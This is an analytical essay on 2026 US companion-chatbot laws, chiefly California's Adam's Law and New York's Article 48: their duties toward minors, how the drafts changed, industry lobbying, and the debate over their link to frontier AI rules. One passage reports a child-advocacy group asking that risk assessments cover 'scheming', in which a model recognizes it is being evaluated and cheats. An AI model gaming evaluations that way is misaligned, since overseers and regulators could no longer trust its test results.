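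If a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after seeing the crisis resources, Oregon's law requires the operator to provide "additional intervention" and to draw on "clinical best practices and expertise" in deciding what that should be. Colorado and Georgia also require escalation, but without the clinical standard. At least two other laws refer indirectly to clinical practice. Hawaii's requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts, and California's SB 243 uses the same phrase. Tobey and colleagues count only Hawaii's.

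Connecticut sets the strictest test for minors. Most states require reasonable measures to prevent certain outputs, but Connecticut forbids a company to offer minors a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" the harmful interactions on the state's list. That list is longer than any other state's and includes offering mental health services, with narrow exceptions. A general-purpose model can produce almost any kind of text if a user words the request cleverly enough, so its maker can make harmful replies rare but can hardly make them impossible. The law's effect will depend largely on whether "reasonably foreseeable" covers replies that a teenager can obtain only with effort. If it does, the safest course for a company would be to keep minors in Connecticut off its assistant.

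Colorado may add more detail by regulation. Its attorney general published proposed rules on 11 August 2026, and Tobey and colleagues thought the rules could shape enforcement. They also counted at least eight state laws that deal only with mental health chatbots, including Utah's. The new California and New York laws do not change the total of twelve states, because both were already on the list.

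### From AB 1064 to Adam's Law

California's new law grew out of AB 1064, the bill that Newsom vetoed in October 2025. The bill's test, like Connecticut's, was what a chatbot was foreseeably capable of doing. Amendments of 5 September had already removed protections for whistleblowers and a restriction on using children's information for training, according to a Senate floor analysis, the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025).

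In his veto message, Newsom warned about an unintended ban and also argued that the state could not prepare young people for a world full of AI by keeping them away from it. He promised to work with legislators on a bill in 2026 that would build on SB 243. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) reprints the message. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the bill's author, blamed the veto on lobbying by the technology industry in her office's press release, *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025).

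Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that had sponsored AB 1064, then proposed a ballot measure, and OpenAI proposed a competing one. The two merged their proposals on 9 January 2026, as Bloomberg Government reported in *OpenAI, Child Safety Group Back Compromise California Measure* (2026). According to Common Sense Media (2026), the joint measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, would have required age assurance, banned advertising targeted at children, and prevented manipulation through emotional dependency or simulated romance.

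Few other groups welcomed the alliance. *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July hearing, describes an open letter from child safety and technology policy groups under the heading "Oppose OpenAI Writing Its Own Regulations in California". One advocacy group, Children Now, complained of loopholes and weak enforcement. Business groups also disliked the ballot route. In a letter of 14 April, *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the new Senate bill unless it was amended, but welcomed it for keeping the subject in the legislature. OpenAI and Common Sense Media put the ballot measure on hold, but much of its content survived because SB 1119 and a parallel Assembly bill built on its framework.

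Industry groups objected to most of the bill's main provisions. The Chamber's coalition said the standard of severe psychological harm "to a reasonable child" was nearly impossible to interpret because children vary so much in development and resilience. It also argued that European audit rules had led to high costs and continuous auditing. TechNet noted that the legislature had removed audits from SB 243 only a year earlier. Because the bill borrowed SB 243's broad definition, TechNet also questioned whether fixed time limits suited a 17-year-old using a productivity assistant for schoolwork. The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, said the assessments and audits would be disproportionately expensive for small companies.

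TechNet also argued that the legislature was acting without evidence, because the first reports under SB 243 are not due until July 2027 and nobody could yet show whether that law was working. This was true, but the count of referrals in those reports would not have taught legislators much about safety.

OpenAI backed the bill at the end, in a letter to Newsom dated 28 August. *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (OpenAI, 2026) supported the bill's main requirements, including independent audits. It emphasized memory, which it called "integral" to a safe experience for teenagers because memory helps ChatGPT recognize concerning patterns. O'Leary (2026), the company's head of global policy, repeated the endorsement publicly on 31 August in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* and presented the company's new ChatGPT for Teens as an example of the same approach.

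The Assembly adopted its last amendments on the day of OpenAI's letter, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026). Gizmodo reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had contacted Newsom before the vote, but that it was unclear whether Altman influenced the changes. The final text allows memory features for older teenagers, as OpenAI wanted. This may reflect OpenAI's lobbying, but TechNet had also objected to the earlier limits on memory.

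The bill passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4 on 31 August, according to *A Victory for Children*, a press release from Senator Steve Padilla's office. Newsom signed it on 10 September. Its official short title, Adam's Law, commemorates Adam Raine, whose parents supported the bill.

### What Adam's Law requires of operators

As enacted, SB 1119 keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, so it very probably covers general-purpose assistants. Its main duties begin on 1 July 2027 and apply to operators that let minors use their products. An operator that bars minors avoids most of these duties but must still publish a description of how it determines users' ages.

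An operator must identify minors using the age signal created by another California law, the Digital Age Assurance Act. From 2027, a parent setting up a child's phone or computer can enter the child's age, and the device or app store passes an age bracket to each app. If that signal is missing, the operator must rely on an age determination under a separate state statute. Alternatively, it can give every user the protections meant for children. The Senate Judiciary Committee notes that a developer that receives an age signal is legally treated as knowing the user's age range, even if it ignores the signal. This removes much of the advantage SB 243 gave operators that never checked users' ages.

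Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, the operator must document a risk assessment about child users. The assessment revolves around "covered harms", of which there are four:

- reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm;
- severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm to a reasonable child;
- a highly offensive intrusion on legally protected privacy;
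- discrimination that violates state or federal law.

The operator must summarize the results and methods of any evaluation of each harm. It must cite the public benchmarks and research it consulted, describe any tests of its own, and name or describe outside experts who helped design new ones. An operator that relied only on public benchmarks must justify that choice. This requirement makes sense because a company can train a model to do well on a published test without making it much safer in real conversations. But the law does not specify which benchmarks are good enough or set a minimum score. An operator that finds a risk must take measures that "reasonably mitigate" it, and can then release the product.

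A "substantial modification" is any update that materially changes the chatbot's functionality or performance. Replacing the underlying model would normally qualify, so a company that does this several times a year would need an assessment each time. A chatbot already on the market in July 2027 seems to need no assessment until its operator substantially modifies it. Operators must publish a child safety policy that describes in general terms how the chatbot prevents and responds to covered harms, but they don't have to publish the assessment or file it with the state.

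The crisis rules go beyond SB 243. The operator must reduce any material risk that the chatbot will promote suicide or self-harm to a child, and must provide a timely referral. If it determines that there is a credible and imminent threat, it must also connect the child directly to a crisis line, notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's (unless that would endanger the child), or do both. The enacted text therefore lets operators choose the crisis line instead of alerting parents, although Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, wrote that they would have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Operators must notify parents, where practicable, only once they know that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. They must then also preserve the relevant records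 for at least three years.

By default, a child can spend no more than an hour in one session and two hours a day across all of an operator's chatbots. Push notifications and memory of earlier conversations are also off by default, but the operator may turn memory on for 16- and 17-year-olds if it has effective safeguards, for example against using memory to extend conversations on risky topics. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings, and parents can block access entirely for children under 16.

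The law also lists fourteen kinds of output that operators must take reasonable measures to prevent when the user is a child. Several are obvious, such as encouraging self-harm or sexual material. Others concern the chatbot's ordinary manner, such as expressing romantic interest, claiming a special understanding of the child, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, or using praise "disproportionate to the context". The chatbot also should not claim to be conscious or capable of emotion, although saying that these questions are unsettled would probably not count as such a claim.

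An added layer of software can handle crisis referrals, but it can't easily satisfy rules about manner. Flattery can run through a whole conversation, and a filter that blocked every overly warm sentence would leave the product barely usable. The practical way to comply is to change how the model replies to minors, through further training or standing instructions. Adam's Law still applies to the operator, but its rules about manner come much closer than SB 243 to regulating the model's behavior.

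### Audits, penalties and lawsuits

Adam's Law contains two alternative audit sections. Which one applies depends on AB 1405, a separate bill that creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. AB 1405 became law on 9 September, as CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) records, so the shorter section should apply once AB 1405 takes effect. The shorter section omits the longer one's requirement that the lead auditor certify the results under penalty of perjury, although the official digest of Adam's Law still mentions it.

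An operator already in the market must have its first audit by 1 January 2029 and another every two years. An operator that enters later needs an audit before launch, as does a substantial modification if the risk assessment shows an increased risk to children. The auditor reports on whether the operator has established and followed policies to comply with the law, what the operator did about the risks it found, and how it tested whether those measures work. The audit mostly examines the company's procedures. The law does not require the auditor to test the chatbot, though the documents should include the operator's own tests.

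The operator sends the attorney general a summary of the audit and publishes a shorter one on its website. The attorney general can demand the full report "for cause" but must keep it confidential. Until 2032, companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from audits. This probably exempts most dedicated companion apps, leaving mainly the large companies that make general assistants subject to audits. That is an odd result for a law about companion chatbots, but it does direct the audits toward the products with the most users.

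Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. An operator that negligently left memory on for 10,000 younger children could owe up to $50 million for that one violation.

Under Adam's Law, families can sue for actual damages if a child suffers actual harm, but emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress. They can sue over violations of the rules on crisis protocols, safeguards and default settings, AI notices, and prohibited outputs. They cannot sue under the law over a skipped risk assessment or audit, because only a public prosecutor can enforce those requirements.

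### What changed between June and August

Amendments weakened the bill somewhat over the summer. The July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes the draft of 25 June, which differs from the enacted law in several ways.

| | Draft of 25 June 2026 | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Every year | Before a new or substantially modified release |
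| Audits | Every year, under rules from the attorney general | First by 2029 for existing operators, then every two years; smaller companies exempt until 2032 |
| Access to audits | Full reports to the attorney general, who could share them with researchers; annual public report | Summaries for the attorney general and the public; full report for cause |
| Notice to a linked parent | Within 12 hours of a substantial risk of any covered harm | As soon as practicable after a credible, imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, or a crisis line connection instead |
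| Memory | Deletion within 48 hours unless a parent agreed otherwise | Off by default, with exceptions for ages 16 and 17 |
| Private lawsuits | Actual and punitive damages | Actual damages |

Researchers lost the most, because they would have been able to study confidential audit reports and now have only the companies' public summaries. For the risk assessment, the June draft directed operators to consider differences between age groups, children's known vulnerabilities and data from actual use. The final version drops those topics and focuses on evaluations and benchmarks, making it more precise about testing but less specific about children.

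Some provisions became stricter. The June draft blocked push notifications only during certain hours, while the final law turns them off by default. The final law also has rules against romantic interest, claims of special understanding, emotional reliance and hiding use from parents, which are missing from the committee's summary of the June draft. Two groups, Parent Collective and the Children's Advocacy Institute, had asked for language from a New York bill that restricted simulated intimacy, and the committee suggested that the bill's author consider it.

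The change to the rule on flattery may suit both sides. The June draft prohibited "excessively sycophantic" replies, defined by whether they were meant to increase engagement or had that effect, and by their likely effect on the user's autonomy. The Chamber's coalition called this subjective and asked for a ban on specific, identifiable conduct. The final rule on excessive praise or flattery still requires judgment, but someone can apply it by reading the conversation, without investigating whether the company was trying to prolong use.

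Industry won less frequent audits, an exemption for smaller companies and the removal of punitive damages. The time limits, private lawsuits and broad definition remain, as does the reference to harm "to a reasonable child", which the coalition found very hard to interpret.

### A gap in early 2027

Adam's Law deletes SB 243's special duties toward known minors: the AI notice, the break reminder and the measures against sexually explicit content. The deletion should take effect on 1 January 2027, because it has no delayed date and SB 1119 was not an urgency bill. The replacement duties start on 1 July.

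Read literally, the text leaves California without most of its companion chatbot protections for minors for six months. The general crisis protocol stays in force, as do the disclosure to users whom the chatbot would otherwise mislead and the warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. The age determination section also has no delayed date, so from January operators must apparently determine users' ages or give everyone the children's protections, even though those protections will not yet be in force.

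The gap looks accidental. TechNet had complained that operators would face two overlapping sets of duties, and the Assembly committee suggested aligning them. Repealing the older set removed the overlap, but the repeal takes effect too early. Another Padilla bill, SB 300, might have covered part of the gap by requiring operators to prevent sexually explicit material when they had reason to know that a user was a minor. The Assembly moved the bill to the inactive file on 30 August, according to GovBuddy's *SB 300* (2026).

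Operators may well keep their existing notices, since they will need similar ones in July. The difference would matter most in court. If a chatbot sent a child sexually explicit images in March 2027, the family could not rely on the deleted duty in SB 243 or the corresponding duty in Adam's Law, and would have to use other law, such as negligence. The legislature could still prevent this by passing an urgency bill.

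### New York's Article 48

New York's 2026 law also applies to general assistants, which its 2025 law may not cover. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), as passed by the legislature, adds Article 48 to the General Business Law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 28 October, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. This gave companies about two months to prepare, a short turnaround, as LaCasse noted in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

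Article 48 covers any generative AI system with a natural language interface that "provides ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs", which describes every general assistant. A research or productivity tool is exempt only if it cannot respond on other topics, so marketing an assistant as a work tool no longer exempts it.

New York's law prohibits twelve categories of "unsafe" features for minors. One category lets the attorney general add other features that simulate companionship or deceive minors. Many of the other categories overlap with California's list, but its wording is often broader than California's.

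| Subject | California: reasonable measures to prevent | New York: prohibited features |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, drugs, disordered eating | Encouraging them | Endorsing, promoting or facilitating them |
| Sexual content | Obscene or sexual abuse material | Sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material |
| Claims about itself | Being human, conscious or capable of emotion | Being human, alive or emotional; deceiving minors about being a machine |
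| Relationships | Romantic interest; special understanding of the child | Any personal or professional relationship, or a role as an authority figure |
| Flattery | Excessive praise or flattery | Any flattery or sycophancy |
| Emotional talk | Encouraging reliance for emotional support | Emotional appeals, personal opinions and unprompted emotional questions |
| Secrecy and help | Discouraging the child from telling an adult; hiding use | Encouraging secrecy or isolation, or discouraging the child from seeking help |
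| Prolonging use | Discouraging breaks; urging frequent return | Putting engagement above safety guardrails |

New York also forbids the chatbot from using personal or health information that a minor provided more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session. Parents can change the default memory setting under Adam's Law, but Article 48 gives them no such choice.

The New York text has no "reasonable measures" qualifier. A feature is unsafe if it generates a prohibited output "at any point" during an interaction, which suggests that one flattering reply could be a violation. An operator could answer that the law prohibits design features, not stray sentences. Courts or the attorney general will have to settle this and decide what "flattery" means, since the text does not define it. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told the Associated Press that the broad wording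 raises questions about how to distinguish ordinary responsiveness from prohibited behavior. A chatbot that tells a child which of two poems is better may be offering a prohibited personal opinion, and one that acts as a tutor may be implying a professional relationship.

These rules can also interfere with crisis detection. A teenager may reveal a problem in small pieces over several weeks, and the restriction on old information would make the pattern harder to see. OpenAI made a similar argument for memory in California. The ban on unprompted emotional questions could also make a chatbot less likely to ask whether a withdrawn user is all right, although it should not stop a direct response to someone who says they are in danger. New York's 2025 law remains in force and requires reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts.

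The age rules may affect adults as much as children. Article 48 defines a "covered minor" as someone the operator actually knows is under 18, but an operator may offer the prohibited features only after using an approved method to determine that the user is not a covered minor. Until the attorney general's rules take effect, the method must guard reasonably against circumvention and cannot rely only on the user's claim to be an adult. Operators must offer more than one method, including at least one that avoids government identification or keeps the user anonymous, and must delete the age data immediately afterward, with limited exceptions. An adult who declines every method would presumably get the children's version, so a child safety law could set the default behavior of a general assistant for everyone in the state.

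Only the attorney general can bring a case under Article 48's enforcement provisions. The penalty is up to $25,000 per violation, and the attorney general can also seek damages, the return of profits, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. For a developer, losing a trained model would probably be worse than any plausible fine. The article requires no risk assessment or audit, so the state will have to learn of violations from complaints and its own investigations.

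### The same 16-year-old in 2027

The new laws would change some things for the 16-year-old who talks to a general assistant for 40 minutes a night and eventually writes that he wants to die. In California after July 2027, the operator can no longer avoid its duties by not asking how old he is. The assistant should not encourage him to depend on it or discourage him from confiding in an adult. The time limits don't affect him, because 40 minutes is below both the hourly and the daily limit. Because he is 16, the assistant may remember him from night to night if the operator has the required safeguards. When he writes that he wants to die, he should see a referral. If the operator judges the threat credible and imminent, it may message his parents, or it may connect him directly to a crisis line, possibly without telling them.

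In New York he could still talk for as long as he liked, but the assistant could not use what he had told it about his life on earlier nights or present itself as his friend. These rules address the nightly attachment more directly than a time limit does. But on the night he mentions suicide, the assistant could not draw on the previous three months of conversation, and Article 48 would not require anyone to notify his parents. If he came to harm, his family would still have to rely on other law to sue.

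### China's rules on humanlike AI

China's measures on humanlike interactive AI, in force since July 2026, protect both adults and children from emotional dependency, while Adam's Law and Article 48 are written for minors. China's draft rules required a person to join the conversation in a suicide crisis. Neither American law requires this, although California operators can offer a crisis line that would connect a child with a person.

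## What people expect these laws to lead to

Most of the argument over companion laws has been about children, and many participants have never commented on frontier rules. Those who have commented disagree about how the two connect. Some advocates expect the companion laws to help bring about frontier rules, while some policy writers fear that they will use up the public concern that frontier rules depend on. Bereaved parents and child-safety groups mostly defend the laws for what they do for users now. Digital rights groups, trade associations and free-market think tanks dislike the laws' methods and don't want other legislatures to copy them. The positions overlap, and people at Common Sense Media have argued for two of them.

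### A path to frontier rules

The AI policy publication Transformer ran *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* about a month after Newsom vetoed AB 1064. The article makes the most direct case that protections for children "may also lay the groundwork for wider action", even on existential risks. People worried about frontier models already want some of these protections, such as transparency requirements. The protections also have unusually broad support. According to Transformer, 90% of Americans want Congress to put protecting children from AI harms ahead of growth in the technology industry.

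Danny Weiss, Common Sense Media's chief advocacy officer, told Transformer that AI products should be tested before children use them, as car seats are. He preferred the original version of AB 1064, which would have required developers to put their products through a safety audit. He thought that asking what harm a product does and how to stop it would benefit people besides children. Sonia Livingstone, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics, prefers regulating the process of building a product to regulating harms, because that can catch risks nobody has thought of yet.

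The car seat comparison supports a duty to test better than it supports any particular test. Evaluating how a chatbot treats a lonely 14-year-old reveals almost nothing about whether the underlying model could help someone build a weapon. But the duty to test might carry over to other risks, along with auditors and officials who have learned to enforce it. Adam's Law creates such a duty and SB 243 does not, so the argument is stronger now than when Weiss made it.

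Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants a similar duty in federal law. In *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care*, its policy director, Brandie Nonnecke, wrote that a duty of care would make developers assess foreseeable risks, add safeguards and keep monitoring for new harms. She compared chatbots with toys and made no claim about frontier models, but frontier rules require much the same work from developers. In *Testimony of Brad R. Carson* (2026), the group's president argued that early choices matter and asked senators whether they would repeat the mistake of Section 230 with AI. That 1996 law, which shields websites from liability for what their users post, dealt with a narrow problem, and 30 years later critics blame it for letting much larger harms go unchecked.

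At least one idea from frontier safety has already entered the debate over a chatbot bill. In April 2026 the Children's Advocacy Institute, a child-law group at the University of San Diego, opposed the early versions of SB 1119 and its Assembly twin. In its letter, *SB 1119 and AB 2023* (2026), the group complained that the bills did not clearly require risk assessments to cover "scheming", by which it meant an AI system recognizing that it is being assessed and cheating. It cited research by OpenAI and the testing organization Apollo Research that had found such behavior in models from all the major developers. The group used the term loosely, and at one point applied it to a chatbot that pretends to be a child's friend. Still, a group that has worked on children's welfare for three decades was asking for assessments to cover a risk that usually interests people who worry about losing control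 of AI. The June draft's list of subjects for the assessment did not include scheming.

In a footnote to the same letter, the Children's Advocacy Institute warned of a problem with reusing these tools. It argued that a law works only if someone can tell when a company has broken it, but rules on risk assessment must stay flexible because the technology changes so fast, and flexible rules are hard to enforce. It concluded that such laws can reliably ensure only that companies do some assessment instead of none, and that legislators should simply prohibit certain practices.

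The advocacy group Encode, which sponsored SB 53, makes a more political argument. Its *Our values and priorities* lists both preventing AI catastrophe and keeping children safe online. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, told Qureshi (2026) in an interview that the aim of advocacy is to build power as well as pass bills. She described a coalition of family-first conservatives, mothers who had lost children to AI companions, performers worried about voice cloning, and AI safety researchers. She said the coalition had so far held off federal preemption of state AI laws.

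The best argument that companion chatbot laws could lead to regulation of general-purpose AI is that a preemption law broad enough to cancel SB 53, California's frontier AI law, could easily cancel SB 243, its companion chatbot law, as well. A parent who lobbies to save one may therefore help to save the other. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, has also combined child safety with the broader case for AI regulation. Its *Head of US Policy on the White House AI Legislative Recommendations* (2026), a statement against preemption without guardrails, accused the White House adviser David Sacks of trying to block child safety legislation in Utah. In 2025, after the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI regulation, the institute's Michael Kleinman spoke of a bipartisan coalition to make AI benefit "our kids and our communities", in remarks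 that Point of View republished.

Revanur also said that each state's law makes the next one easier to pass, but her examples were all frontier bills. Newsom vetoed the ambitious SB 1047 before he signed SB 53, and Illinois later adopted the outside audits that California had dropped. These examples don't show that a crisis protocol helped any of the bills pass. She thought the frontier laws were valuable mainly because they built regulatory capacity in states that could act quickly if Congress did not. Companion laws could also build that capacity, depending on which office handles them. Adam's Law and Article 48 rely on attorneys general, whose staff could use the experience in other AI cases, while reports under SB 243 go to a suicide prevention office.

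Some of the same people work on both companion chatbot laws and frontier AI laws. Adam Billen, Encode's co-executive director, worked on the RAISE Act, SB 53 and protections for children who use AI companions, according to his Encode staff profile (*Adam Billen*). Bruce Reed, who led President Biden's executive order on AI and secured voluntary commitments from frontier developers, now runs Common Sense Media's AI work, according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media’s Youth AI Safety Institute*.

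The coalition is broad, but a politician can evidently support rules for children's chatbots and still oppose most other state rules on AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation supports the CHATBOT Act, a federal bill to give parents control over their children's chatbot use. Other supporters include the American Federation of Teachers and the America First Policy Institute, according to *Curtis, Colleagues Introduce Bill Giving Parents Control Over Kids' AI Chatbot Use*, from Senator Curtis's office. The Senate Commerce Committee (2026) published a statement from Encode calling the bill "a smart, bipartisan step forward." Senator Ted Cruz, one of the bill's sponsors, had also proposed the failed moratorium on state AI regulation.

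If there is a path from companion chatbot laws to broader AI regulation, it should be easiest to see in the career of Alex Bores, the New York assemblymember who carried both the RAISE Act and S. 9051-B, the bill that became Article 48. LaCasse reported that when Hochul signed the second bill, Bores said New York was "raising the floor yet again". His plan for Congress also included both children's safety and frontier safety, according to Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026).

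But Bores has generally defended each law separately. He told WSKG (2025), a public broadcaster, that New York needed its first AI companion rules because the technology was unpredictable and some companies were not diligent. He presented S. 9051-B as a way to prevent deaths like Adam Raine's, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026). TechSpective's *Prudent Guardrails for the AI Race* (2025), which draws on an interview with him, praises the RAISE Act for separating existential risk from deepfakes and hiring bias. Bores has worked on both subjects without saying that one law leads to the other.

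Another argument, which has no clear author, is that once a state has told a company how its model must treat a suicidal teenager, the company will find it harder to deny that a state may regulate the model's behavior in other situations. Senator Padilla came close to this argument when he predicted, in his office's press release *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, that SB 243's safeguards would "become the bedrock for further regulation". He may have meant only further regulation of chatbots, which has followed. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press, in the story that ABC News carried, that states were moving from disclosure and crisis protocols to the underlying design of chatbots. If courts accept them, laws on design would be a better precedent for regulating models than a requirement to show a hotline notice.

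### A substitute for frontier rules

In *AI & Child Safety*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argued that narrow rules for children could get in the way of broader ones. He was writing after the Raine lawsuit, when OpenAI had just promised parental controls and automatic age detection. In his account, governments make AI policy at flashpoints, where AI touches something voters already care about. A flashpoint such as a teenager's death creates pressure that legislators could use to write lasting rules for advanced AI. Companies would prefer a narrow fix, such as an age gate or a special mode for children, because they expect it to end the pressure.

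Leicht thinks these fixes also fail to protect children. Some children lie about their age or pester their parents for an adult account, and others move to products with fewer safeguards. He cited the jump in downloads of VPNs, which hide a user's location, after Britain introduced its online safety law. A failed fix can still help the company, which can say after the next death that its system worked and that the child, the parents or the school did something wrong. By his reasoning, each fix also draws some public attention away from a larger problem, the influence of persuasive AI on everyone who uses it.

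Leicht's argument requires narrow fixes to calm the public without protecting many children. These two conditions are in some tension, because if the fixes don't work, the deaths and lawsuits should continue, and so should the pressure on legislators. The fixes could still calm the public, since shifting blame is easier than preventing harm, but SB 243 did not do so for long in California. The state's legislature passed a much stricter law less than a year later.

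Leicht still thought the moment was a rare chance to lay the foundations for federal law on frontier AI, which puts him closer to Encode than his warning suggests. He wanted legislators to set safety goals and let licensed private organizations work out how to meet them. He also warned against rules that suit only today's chatbots and against shallow measures that a company could train its model to satisfy.

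The laws of 2026 do only moderately well by these standards. They go far beyond age gates by regulating a chatbot's manner, and Adam's Law adds assessments and audits. But their strictest rules protect only minors, and California's time limits are based on the assumption that people will keep using AI in chat sessions. Adam's Law also lets operators choose the benchmarks, which makes the shallow measures he warned about more likely. Both laws rely on operators to determine age, so a company could still blame a child who got around the check.

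Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, told Transformer that he was glad policymakers took child safety seriously but feared "a patchwork of different laws targeting different risks in different ways". He would start with federal rules on transparency and audits for frontier companies and treat risks to children as one part of that framework. In his view, a state that starts with child safety laws may end up with duties that don't fit together, even if each one is sensible.

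People also argue that child-safety bills take up legislators' limited time and let politicians claim that they have dealt with AI. This argument has no clear author, though Leicht came close to it when he warned that policymakers might find narrow solutions "and call it a day". The legislative tracking firm MultiState supplied some evidence for it in *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026), which describes a shift in New York's 2026 session from regulating AI developers to regulating particular uses, including companion chatbots. But New York had already passed the RAISE Act, a frontier AI law, so its legislators may have moved on because they had finished that work, not because chatbots distracted them from it.

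A more concrete threat came from Washington, where Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated with the White House in 2026 over a package that would pair children's online safety rules with preemption of state AI laws. According to IAPP's *The plan to trade kids’ safety rules for AI preemption*, her office wanted it to include the Kids Online Safety Act and age verification. Transformer's *The White House is trying to make AI a partisan issue again* describes an earlier White House framework for federal AI legislation that opposed stronger state rules and did not mention a national policy on frontier risk. If Congress combined the framework's approach to preemption with Blackburn's rules for children, it would trade state frontier laws for child protection.

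Blackburn's office promised that the deal would not preempt every law on AI or child safety. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank that urged the White House to walk away, wrote that the deal would bar states only from regulating the subjects in the package. In that case, SB 53 might survive, but the companion laws could be in more danger. Some child-safety groups wanted to add the GUARD Act, a bill to ban minors from using AI companions, which would clearly bring chatbots into the package.

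In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, Leicht suggested that Congress preempt more state AI legislation in return for narrow measures on frontier safety. Such a deal might establish frontier rules but override state companion laws.

### Protection for its own sake

Megan Garcia, Sewell Setzer's mother, testified for SB 243 at several hearings. In a press release from Senator Padilla's office after Newsom signed it, she said there was finally a law requiring companies to protect users who express suicidal thoughts. She also said the law would stop chatbots from talking to a child about suicide at all, though a required protocol can't guarantee that. Her reasons did not concern frontier models. In the same release, Jodi Halpern, a physician and bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, described "a public health obligation" to protect vulnerable people and monitor chatbots for harm.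 She mentioned children, older people with cognitive impairment, and people with delusional disorders.

Other parents and child-safety groups have made similar arguments. Before a Senate committee considered chatbot bills in April 2026, families wrote to leading senators to urge strict safeguards and accused companies of putting profit ahead of children's safety, according to Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026). In its *Statement on the GUARD Act* (2025), the children's advocacy group Fairplay supported the parents' efforts to prevent harm to more children. When Hochul signed Article 48, the president of New York's main teachers' union said that children deserved to build human connections without technology in the way. *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) reports that remark and cites a June study by the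 research organization RAND, which found that 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had used chatbots for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed.

These statements imply, without saying so outright, that the laws should be judged only by what they do for such users, and that makes sense. A hotline notice costs a company little and could matter a great deal to the person who sees it. If it helps, it was worth requiring even if no legislature passes another AI law. Anyone who valued the rule mainly as a precedent might also write it badly, for example by insisting on an audit that does little for children because it would be a useful model for other laws.

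This standard is fairly demanding, and several child-safety groups thought SB 243 failed it. CalMatters (2025) reported that Common Sense Media and Tech Oversight backed AB 1064 instead. Weiss complained that SB 243 did not go far enough, according to StateScoop's *Newsom vetoes AI safety bill aimed at companion chatbots*. Common Sense Media called the veto of AB 1064 "deeply disappointing" in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025). It later described New York's 2026 bill as a model for other states, but that statement was about children's safety, not wider AI rules (Common Sense Media, 2026).

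The Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative think tank, would go further. Its model bill, published in *Safeguarding Children from AI Companion Chatbots*, would keep AI companions away from children entirely because, it says, parents cannot find and block every one themselves. Garcia has taken a similar position, telling lawmakers and others that chatbots in their current form were not safe for children and that proper age verification would save lives, according to IAPP's *Age, content restrictions could be coming next for AI chatbots*.

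The Children's Advocacy Institute objected to the early versions of SB 1119 for a different reason. It compared chatbots that profess affection for children with romance scams and argued that reminders and time limits treat only the symptoms. It pointed out that a chatbot could repeat the required notice and then ask whether being human matters between friends. The group also rejected the bills' focus on "severe" psychological harm, arguing that no state would let a toy maker cause children minor burns. The bill's drafters later added limits on romantic interest and claims of special understanding, which partly address the first complaint, but they kept the word "severe."

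Judging the laws by their effects on users also means counting the benefits they might reduce. The Future of Privacy Forum cites a Stanford study in which 3% of young adults who used a companion chatbot said it had temporarily stopped their suicidal thoughts. The evidence of harm is also less settled than Halpern suggested when she said companion chatbots appear to be at least as addictive as social media. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *AI Chatbots* (2026) found little scientific evidence that particular design features cause emotional harm across the population, although a growing number of studies link chatbot use with such harm. It attributed the limited evidence partly to how new the technology is, and noted a lack of independent safety testing and incident reporting. This uncertainty is a stronger reason to require better data than to delay crisis referrals, which don't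 depend on the chatbot having caused the crisis.

### A bad precedent

Critics of the laws have mostly attacked their age checks, overlapping duties and vague limits on speech. In September 2025, technology groups asked Newsom to veto SB 243 and AB 1064, citing the bills' effects on free speech and the difficulty of complying, according to Daily Journal's *Tech groups ask Newsom to veto child chatbot restriction bills* (2025). The critics include both opponents of most technology regulation and people who mainly want to protect users from surveillance and censorship.

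The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which has concentrated on the GUARD Act, argues that the bill defines an AI companion so ambiguously that cautious companies would block teenagers from many kinds of services, including homework help and customer service. The bill would lock out any teenager the age check classified as a minor, with no option for parental consent and no way to appeal a mistake. Even well-meant speech rules are a problem when they are vague, because a company facing penalties will usually restrict more than the law requires.

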